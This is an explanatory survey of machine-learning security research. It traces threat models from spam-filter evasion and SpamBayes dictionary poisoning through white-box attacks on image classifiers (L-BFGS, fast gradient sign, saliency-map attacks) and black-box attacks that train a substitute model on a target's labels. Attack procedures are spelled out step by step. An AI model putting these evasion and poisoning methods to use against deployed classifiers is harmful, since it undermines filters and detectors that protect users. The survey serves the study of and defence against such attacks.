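# How Adversarial Examples and Membership Inference Changed Machine-Learning Threat Models

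## What a threat model is and what the early ones covered

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can see and can change. Two kinds of attack, adversarial examples and membership inference, changed how people write threat models for machine learning. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model misclassify it or otherwise misbehave, such as an image with slightly changed pixels or a spam message padded with harmless words. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record, such as a patient's hospital file, was in the model's training data. Research on adversarial examples in neural networks grew quickly after 2013, and research on membership inference after 2016.

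Threat models for learned systems predate research on both adversarial examples and membership inference. Most of the early ones came from people who worked on spam filters and network intrusion detectors. This early work included several ideas that later papers made famous, some fully worked out and others only mentioned briefly.

### A small classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to a class. Take a spam filter that looks at two numbers only: $x_1$, how often the word "free" occurs in a message, and $x_2$, how often "meeting" occurs. It computes

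$$z = 2x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and labels the message spam if $p$ is above 0.5. The numbers 2, −1.5 and −1 are the model's parameters, the form of the calculation is its architecture, and $p$ is its confidence score. Running the finished filter on a new message is inference. A message with "free" twice and no "meeting" gives $z = 3$ and $p = 0.95$, so the filter blocks it.

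To train the model, the developer collects messages with known labels and picks a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is on one message. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For the message above, the loss is 0.05 if it is spam and 3.05 if it is not. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss over the training set. It usually finds them with the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each parameter. Each step moves every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its slope.

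One can also hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. For the spam message, the slope is negative for "free" and positive for "meeting", so adding "meeting" raises the loss. Adding it three times lowers $z$ to −1.5 and $p$ to 0.18, and the resulting message is a simple adversarial example that gets through the filter. Membership inference relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the training messages in particular. A very low loss on a message is therefore a hint, but not proof, that it was in the training set.

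Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, noted in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that training assumes stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker can break this assumption by tampering with the training data or by sending unusual inputs after training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues called violations of stationarity the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms.

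### The parts of a threat model

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities. For learned models, it helps to split this profile into the attackers' goal, what they know, what they can access and what they can change.

The goal is what the attacker gains from an error. A virus author wants a detector to pass a malicious file (a false negative), while an unscrupulous merchant may want a detector to block a competitor's customers (false positives).

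The attacker's knowledge covers the learning algorithm, the features (the measurements that the model takes of an input) and the data. The Berkeley authors assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs's principle from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. They are less sure that the attacker knows the training data, since organisations often protect user data separately. Huang and colleagues warn that assuming an attacker who knows everything makes the analysis overly pessimistic.

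Access is what the attacker can observe of the model. In the vocabulary that later became standard, a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Label-only access is black-box access that returns the predicted class but no confidence score. A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can influence it or learn from it.

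Huang and colleagues distinguish two models of an attacker's power to change data. Under insertion, the attacker controls a few data points completely, like a spammer who can write any message but can send only so many. Under alteration, the attacker can change every data point, but only to a limited degree. In their example of alteration, an attacker poisons a detector of anomalous traffic on a backbone network by adding junk traffic while the detector trains. Poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. By raising average link traffic by 10%, an attacker who could see only the traffic at one entry point increased the detector's miss rate for later denial-of-service attacks from 3.67% to 28%. A cap on alteration is similar to what later papers call a perturbation budget, the limit on how far an attacker may alter an input.

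### Evading spam filters, 2004 and 2005

Spammers were editing their messages to evade learned filters long before researchers described adversarial examples in neural networks, and two papers formalized the problem.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and payoffs. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of word changes that brings the total below the filter's threshold, and sends the original message if those changes would cost more than they earn. In the main experiments, a spam message that got through was worth 20 units and each added word cost one, so the spammer could add up to 20 words before the cost exceeded the gain.

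Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. A second filter, which they designed to anticipate the spammer's best move, missed 93 when the spammer could add words and 164 when the spammer could only use synonyms.

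That recovery depends on generous assumptions. Both players know all of each other's parameters, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. The spammer also believes that the filter is naive, and nobody has tampered with the training data. Barreno and colleagues later pointed out that the game is set up so that the defence is always one step ahead of the attack, and that if the spammer disguises nothing, the improved filter gets some messages wrong that the ordinary one got right. When Dalvi's team ran the game for many rounds in the word-adding case, it never settled. Words that made spam look innocent lost their value once spammers used them, then regained it when spammers moved on.

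*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. Its attacker has label-only access, meaning they can submit any input but learn only whether the classifier calls it malicious. Lowd and Meek call these submissions "membership queries", a term from learning theory that is unrelated to membership in a training set. The attacker also knows the features, has one example of each class, and has a cost function that increases as a message departs from the ideal sales pitch. The attacker must find the message that minimizes this function among those the classifier accepts, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

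For a linear classifier (one that, like the toy filter, compares a weighted sum with a threshold) with continuous features, the method runs as follows:

1. Start from the malicious example and change its features one by one to match the innocent example. When the label flips, the last feature changed must carry some weight.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the input sits just beside the decision boundary, the border between the two classes.
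3. From there, move each of the other features until the label flips. The distance gives that feature's weight relative to the one from step 1.
4. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, just far enough to cross the boundary.

Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can bring the cost of the result as close to the minimum as they like. The problem is harder with yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Lowd and Meek still give an efficient algorithm that finds a result with at most twice the minimum number of changes when all changes cost the same.

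This is a strong result about simple classifiers, but as Huang and colleagues point out, it assumes the attacker can submit feature vectors directly. A real spammer has to write an email that maps to the desired features, and such an email may not exist. With hundreds of thousands of word features, even a polynomial number of queries may be too many. But a real spammer does not need the lowest-cost message, only one whose cost is low enough. In both papers the attacker edits only malicious messages, and the cost of an edit is lost sales. Whether a human reader would notice the change matters only if it hurts the pitch.

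### Three axes

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues set attacks of this kind inside a wider scheme with three axes, which the 2010 paper refined.

Influence separates causative attacks, in which the attacker affects the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe or exploit the trained model without affecting its training. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors, usually by blocking legitimate inputs, that the system becomes useless. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed on any input in a broad class. Evasion attacks like those studied by Dalvi or by Lowd and Meek are exploratory integrity attacks.

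The combinations give eight classes. Barreno and colleagues illustrate them with a spam filter:

| Attack | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Mis-train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Mis-train it to pass any one of several variants |
| Causative, availability | Mis-train it to block one particular message | Mis-train it to block much of the normal mail |
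| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Disguise whichever spam message gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | Flood one inbox with bounces and angry replies | Flood any of several inboxes |

The example for the top row is a hypothetical spammer whose pitch is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends an innocent message made of the same words in a different order. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two messages apart, so once it has trained on the innocent one, it will let the pitch through.

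### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Huang and colleagues use SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time, to show how the parts of a threat model fit together. The experiments come from a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

The attacker sends emails that the victim's organisation will later include when it retrains the filter. He controls the text but not the headers, and his messages always enter training with the label "spam", which is accurate. He fills each with an entire dictionary. For each word, SpamBayes computes a raw score

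$$P_S(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h(w)$ the share of legitimate ones. (It then smooths the score towards a prior value, which matters little for a word with many occurrences.) Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in two legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. After 101 dictionary emails it is 0.98. A common word that occurs in half the legitimate mail and 30% of the spam hardly moves, from 0.375 to 0.386. So the damage falls on rare words. Any particular rare word is unlikely to turn up in the next email, but most emails contain several, and SpamBayes gives the most weight to words with extreme scores.

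Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter that had 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. They wrote attack emails using a dictionary of 90,000 words common on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Adding 101 of these emails, 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. That count makes the attack look slightly smaller than it was, because the emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a defender could have used message length as a clue.

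On the three axes, the dictionary attack is causative because it works through training, violates availability because its direct effect is to block good mail, and is indiscriminate. A spammer profits because a user who keeps losing real mail will switch the filter off and see the advertisements. Huang and colleagues say they chose availability because an integrity attack would have needed users to mark spam as legitimate, a mistake users rarely make.

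In a focused variant, the attacker guesses words from one email that he wants to suppress, such as a rival's bid for a contract. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the classification changed for 60% of the target emails, though there were only 20 targets. As a defence, the group proposed measuring each candidate email's effect on accuracy and discarding the harmful ones. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not detect the focused emails, because their harm shows up only on a message that has not yet arrived.

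### What the surveys anticipated

Some later developments have clear predecessors in this early work. The 2010 paper describes an attacker who treats the classifier as an oracle and queries it for labels. At the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, John Graham-Cumming described an attacker who trains a second spam filter on feedback from the target and uses it to find words that get spam through. The second filter is a substitute model, which the attacker trains to imitate the target and attacks in its place. Both the 2006 and the 2011 papers mention his talk. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that testing an algorithm against one type of attack would lead to an arms race, as attackers devised types that the test had left out. The 2010 paper suggests overloading a filter with images that take a lot of computation to process. Huang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence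 against evasion.

The 2010 analysis was narrow in scope, though. It covers two classes, malicious and benign, and leaves models with more classes to future work. Its case studies are spam, viruses and network traffic, where an attacker already has a harmful input to get past the detector.

The 2006 and 2010 taxonomies divide security violations into integrity and availability, with no category for privacy. The 2006 paper notes that knowledge of the decision boundary might let an attacker infer confidential information about the training set, but in its scheme the attacker mostly learns about the model in order to fool it. Huang and colleagues made the leak a violation in its own right in 2011, seven years before Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published their systematization of security and privacy in machine learning. They describe an attacker who probes a released statistic, model or classifier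 to learn about its training data, and another who controls some of the training examples and manipulates the system into revealing others.

Their remedy was differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a set amount. In the version that they use, two databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ differ in a single record, and a randomised procedure $M$ must satisfy

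$$\Pr(M(D_1) = t) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr(M(D_2) = t)$$

for every possible output $t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no output can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one database than under the other.

To show how much protection differential privacy gives, the Berkeley paper considers an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every record except one. For each value the missing record could take, the attacker simulates the outputs that $M$ would produce, then queries the real system and picks the value whose simulation fits best. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the number of queries grows more slowly than the database, the attack fails with high probability. Later membership inference is also based on simulating the model with and without a record and comparing the results, but in 2011 this was a thought experiment. Geneticists had already shown in 2008 that published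 aggregate statistics can reveal who took part in a study, but the Berkeley paper does not report trying to find out whose records were in the training data of an actual classifier.

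## How adversarial examples are found when the model is known

In early spam research, attackers edited word counts to get past simple filters. In 2013 two groups of researchers extended the idea to neural networks and other nonlinear models. Both considered a white-box attacker, who can compute the gradient of the model's output, or of its loss, with respect to the input.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. An image classifier ends with one score per class, which it converts into probabilities. During training, backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Continuing the same calculation back to the input gives the slope with respect to each pixel.

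### The smallest change that flips a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give it a particular wrong label. They treat the image as a list $x$ of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. For a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $r$, with one number per pixel, that solves

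$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

$\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The constraint $f(x+r)=l$ requires the classifier to give the altered image the label the attacker chose, and $x+r \in [0,1]^m$ keeps every pixel in the valid range, so the result is still an image.

This problem is hard to solve exactly, partly because a label either changes or does not, which leaves the attacker no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the label constraint with the loss:

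$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to $l$, so the second term pulls the image towards the wrong class while $c\,|r|$ keeps it near the original. If $c$ is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its label. If $c$ is too small, the label flips, but the image changes more than it has to. The attacker therefore tries several values of $c$ to find the one that gives the adversarial example closest to the original (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). For each value, Szegedy's group ran L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that uses recent gradients to estimate how the gradient is changing. The result is approximate because a neural network's loss can have many local minima.

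This is a targeted attack, since the attacker chooses a specific wrong label $l$. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, so the constraint becomes $f(x+r) \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and the attacker raises the loss for $y$ instead of lowering the loss for $l$. An untargeted attack is enough to make a car miss a stop sign, but making the car read the sign as a specific speed limit takes a targeted one. The smallest untargeted change is the smallest of the targeted changes across all wrong labels. With only two classes, as in spam filtering, the two goals are the same.

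Szegedy and colleagues tried the method on AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet photo collection; a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images; and small networks trained on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. They report finding an adversarial example very close to the original for every image they tried. They made AlexNet classify every photo in a randomly chosen set as "ostrich", with an average pixel change of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

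One network trained on MNIST misclassified 1.64% of unaltered test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to 0%, while random noise about five times as large caused only a 5% error rate. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled separately trained networks. This property, called transfer, matters most to attackers who cannot see the model.

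### Evading a malware detector

Biggio, Corona and colleagues started from security software. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), considers a detector that computes a score $g(x)$ and flags an input as malicious if the score is above zero. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x^0$ and solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

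where $d$ measures distance and $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget. Szegedy's attacker fixes the outcome and minimizes the change, while Biggio's attacker fixes the largest acceptable change and pushes the score as low as possible. Biggio and colleagues chose this version because a defender could stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. The attack moves the input downhill along the gradient in small steps, and whenever a step goes over the budget, it moves the input back to the nearest allowed point.

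"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" tested a gradient-based attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them could break the file. With thresholds set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, a linear support vector machine (a weighted-sum classifier that leaves a wide margin between the classes) almost always missed the malware after 5 to 10 additions. Against this detector, the attack adds the keyword weighted most heavily toward "harmless" until its count reaches the cap, then moves to the next, much like the last step of Lowd and Meek's method.

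Neural networks seemed much more resistant. Biggio and colleagues explain that the network's score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. They added a term that pulls the input towards regions with many harmless files, which gave the search a gradient to follow again. The apparent resistance had come partly from the search method. Their attack also differs from Szegedy's in that the altered PDF has to keep working as malware but does not have to look unchanged.

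### One step along the gradient's sign

L-BFGS is slow because it computes many gradients for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to derive an attack that needs only one.

Let the model's score be $w^\top x$, the sum of each feature times its weight, and let the attacker add a perturbation $\eta$. The score becomes

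$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, a perturbation budget unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy. Each feature contributes $w_i\eta_i$ to the shift, and this is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The best perturbation is therefore $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. With $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, it raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the sign of every $\eta_i$.

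Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of size 0.05, and gives an input a score of +0.8, where a positive score means class A. The attacker moves every feature by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, which flips the class. With ten features, the same change to each feature would have lowered the score by only 0.01. If each of the 1,000 features moved up or down by 0.02 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the typical shift in the score would be about 0.03, too little to flip the class.

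For a neural network, the attacker treats the loss $J$ as approximately linear near the input:

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\nabla_x J$ for the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient now plays the part that $w$ played in the linear model, so the perturbation that raises the approximate loss the most is

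$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the untargeted form of the fast gradient sign method. A targeted attack uses the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

On the MNIST test set with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the method made a maxout network (a network with piecewise-linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Networks of this type got about 1% of unaltered digits wrong. A softmax classifier, a linear model for several classes, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these changes are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues consider the test fair because MNIST pixels mostly mean "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits. A step of 0.007, the smallest in an 8-bit image,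 was enough to change the label of an ImageNet photo.

### Changing only a few pixels

The gradient sign method changes almost every pixel a little. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, took the opposite approach, changing few pixels by a lot. Their attack is targeted and needs the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data. It repeats the following steps:

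1. Compute the Jacobian, a table with the slope of every class's output for every input feature. For an MNIST image this is a 784-by-10 table. Gradient sign attacks use the slope of a single number, the loss.
2. Give each feature $i$ a score for the target class $t$. The score is zero if raising the feature would lower the output for $t$ or raise the total output of the other classes. Otherwise it is

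$$S(x,t)[i] = \frac{\partial F_t(x)}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left|\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

3. Set the feature with the highest score to its maximum value.
4. Stop if the network now outputs $t$ or the number of changed features has reached the limit. Otherwise start again from the altered input.

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met the condition in step 2, so on MNIST they scored pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and another has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets the condition alone, but together their slopes are 4.5 and −5.9, so changing both raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the others.

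"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" reports an attack on LeNet, an established digit classifier, that made 270,000 attempts to turn each of 30,000 MNIST images into all nine other digits. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, and 97.10% of attempts succeeded. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Including the failures, which used the whole limit, the average was 4.44%. The attack raised each changed pixel to its maximum value. A version that lowered pixels to zero succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

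Such changes are easy to see, so the group also tested whether 349 online participants could still read the digits. Participants correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of pixels changed. Beyond that level, accuracy fell to 71%. The attack therefore keeps the digit legible to most people, a weaker requirement than making the change invisible.

The 89.4% and 97.10% figures can't be used to rank the two attacks, because the attacks had different goals, were tested on different networks, and put different limits on how the image may change. The first limits how much each pixel may change, and the second limits how many pixels may change. Szegedy's method uses a third measure, the overall length of the change.

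### Pockets, straight lines and tilted boundaries

Researchers have not agreed on why these attacks work. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form tiny pockets. Each pocket would be so improbable that it almost never turns up in a test set, but the pockets would be so densely scattered that nearly every test image has one close to it, just as every real number has a rational number close to it. They said they did not know how common the pockets were.

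Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity was the main cause of adversarial examples. Many networks use units that are linear in pieces because they make training easier, and developers tune other types to stay in their nearly linear range. In such networks, many small changes to the input add up, as in the 1,000-feature example. When Goodfellow's group moved an image steadily along the gradient sign direction, the network kept misclassifying it over a wide, unbroken range of step sizes, whereas the pocket theory implies that an attacker would have to land on precise points. Combining twelve networks helped little, as the ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against it. The success of a one-step attack based on a linear approximation also supports the linearity theory, but it shows only that networks are linear enough for the attack to work, not that linearity is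 the main cause.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument unconvincing. They described classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples, so linearity and many dimensions are not enough by themselves to produce them. They also noted that the examples that fool a linear model on images of threes and sevens look very different from those that fool a deep network on ImageNet.

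Another explanation for adversarial examples is that the decision boundary is tilted and passes close to the data. Suppose the first of two features is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always almost zero. A classifier with the score $x_1 + 20x_2$ gets every normal input right, but an attacker can flip an input with $x_1 = 1$ by moving $x_2$ from 0 to −0.06. The training data contain too little variation in $x_2$ to penalize the large weight. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured that adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, removes this tilt. Their conjecture does not show that tilting explains all adversarial examples.

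### Features that people do not use

In both the linear and the tilting accounts, the model responds to something irrelevant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it often responds to real patterns that people do not notice. For them, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

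$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a network will learn to use non-robust features as well as ears and tails.

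To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a normal classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They picked a wrong label for each training image and used a targeted attack to alter the image slightly so that the classifier output that label. They then stored the altered image under the wrong label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photos with their correct labels.

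| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test photos |
|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photos, random wrong labels | 63.3% |
| Altered photos, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would get 10% right. The last row is the strongest evidence. If the altered cats are always labeled "deer", a network that learns what cats look like will call normal cats deer. The new network could get 43.7% right only if the perturbations contained patterns that also predict the true class in ordinary photos. The theory also explains transfer, since different networks trained on similar data would learn the same patterns.

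The experiment shows that some adversarial examples work this way, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. They also report Gabriel Goh's finding that a little of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from robust features that leaked through.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabeling experiment and again got accuracy well above chance. They then tried to measure how many adversarial examples use patterns in the data. For each model they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. If an adversarial example also shifted the output of those four, they took it to be using patterns in the data. If it did not, they called it an adversarial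 bug, a blind spot of that one model. Small rotations, crops and color changes of the kind used in training restored the original label about 86% of the time for examples built to fool only one model, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

Many of the successful examples with very small perturbations were bugs, while most of those with larger perturbations used features of the data. Crawford and colleagues say the two types probably lie on a continuum. The method assumes that separate training runs settle on similar boundaries, which may not hold for every design.

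Crawford's replication weakened another part of the 2019 argument by Ilyas and colleagues. They had built a "robust" dataset meant to contain only the features used by an adversarially trained model, and reported that normal training on it produced a fairly robust network. In the replication, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, a network trained this way classified 2.0% of adversarial examples correctly, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford attributes this to non-robust features that remain in the dataset.

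### Superposition

Some recent work looks for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. The overlap causes little trouble on normal inputs because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their small effects on one target feature add up, as the small changes did in the linear example.

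Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody has a way to control superposition in real networks, so in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure. They attribute the relabeling result to perturbations activating overlapping combinations of useful features. They also write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

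Later papers treat superposition as part of the explanation for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. On an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The paper still describes the origins of adversarial examples as an open question.

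### Accuracy and the attack surface

These attacks widened the attack surface that threat models had to cover. In the spam and malware work, attackers mostly started with something harmful and tried to disguise it. With image classifiers, an attacker can start from an ordinary photo of anything, so every input the model accepts is a possible point of attack. Images the network had trained on were no safer than new ones, as Papernot's attack succeeded on 97.05% of attempts with training images and the same percentage with test images.

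High test accuracy gave no protection. In Szegedy's MNIST experiments, forcing a linear classifier's weights to stay very small raised its test error to 20%, but reducing its accuracy to zero took an average input change of 0.14. The two most accurate networks, with errors of 1.54% and 1.64%, needed changes less than half as large. Test accuracy is an average over inputs that resemble the training data, so it doesn't measure how a model handles the worst input an attacker can reach. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training for accuracy alone can make the problem worse, because it encourages a network to use the non-robust features that an attacker can flip.

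## Attacks that see only a model's answers

The white-box attacks on neural networks all start from a gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Keeping a model on a company's own servers and returning only its answers therefore looked like a real barrier. Szegedy's comparison with random noise had shown that guessing is a poor replacement for the gradient, and training another model on the attacker's own data could take tens of thousands of labeled examples.

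Transfer largely removed the need for the target model's gradients. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) generalized Szegedy's finding. An adversarial example for one model often fools another with a different architecture or training set, provided both models do the same task. The attacker still needs a gradient, but can compute it on any similar model.

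### Training a copy on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to get a similar model cheaply. Their attacker has label-only access, does not know the architecture and holds no large dataset. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, the attack runs as follows:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
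2. Choose an architecture that suits the task. The exact choice matters little.
3. Send every image in the set to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train a substitute model on these images and labels.
5. From each image $x$, make a new one by taking a small step in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, and add it to the set:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

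6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few times. Then run the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and send the results to the target.

Here $O(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, $F_{O(x)}$ is the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size, usually 0.1. Step 5 keeps the number of queries manageable. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful. Steps along the gradient lead to inputs where the label is likely to change, so the target's answers help locate its decision boundary. Since the set doubles each round, 100 seeds require 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds cut the six-round total to 2,000.

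The team tested the attack on three online services that train a classifier on data that customers upload. MetaMind's service returned a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy and revealed nothing about its design. The attack made it misclassify 84.24% of altered digits when the team built its substitute model starting from 150 MNIST test images. When the team started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad instead, the classifier misclassified 78.72%, even though that substitute classified only 67% of normal test digits correctly. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of altered digits and Google's 88.94%. Both classifiers got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong.

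These tests were fairly easy. The perturbation budget was 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white, and the digits are small and simple. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, a linear type that Goodfellow's white-box attack had already fooled almost every time, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about deep networks. The researchers had also uploaded the training data themselves. On a traffic-sign classifier that they trained locally, 64% to 69% of the examples transferred. Only 1.31% transferred to a digit classifier adversarially trained with the same budget. *ZOO* (2017), a paper on a rival attack, describes the substitute method as hard to scale to ImageNet.

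Still, the experiments showed that hiding a model's parameters is not enough to protect it. They also showed that gradient masking, in which a defender leaves the target without a useful gradient, can fail because the attacker can compute the gradient on the copy instead.

### Why targeted examples rarely transfer

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer at ImageNet scale without querying the target while making the examples. They used five public networks (three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photos that all five classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the others.

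Between 61% and 95% of untargeted examples fooled another network, with a typical pixel change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is more than ten times the change Szegedy's white-box attack needed on AlexNet. Examples with very small changes transferred poorly. Another network gave targeted examples the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time, and larger changes did not help.

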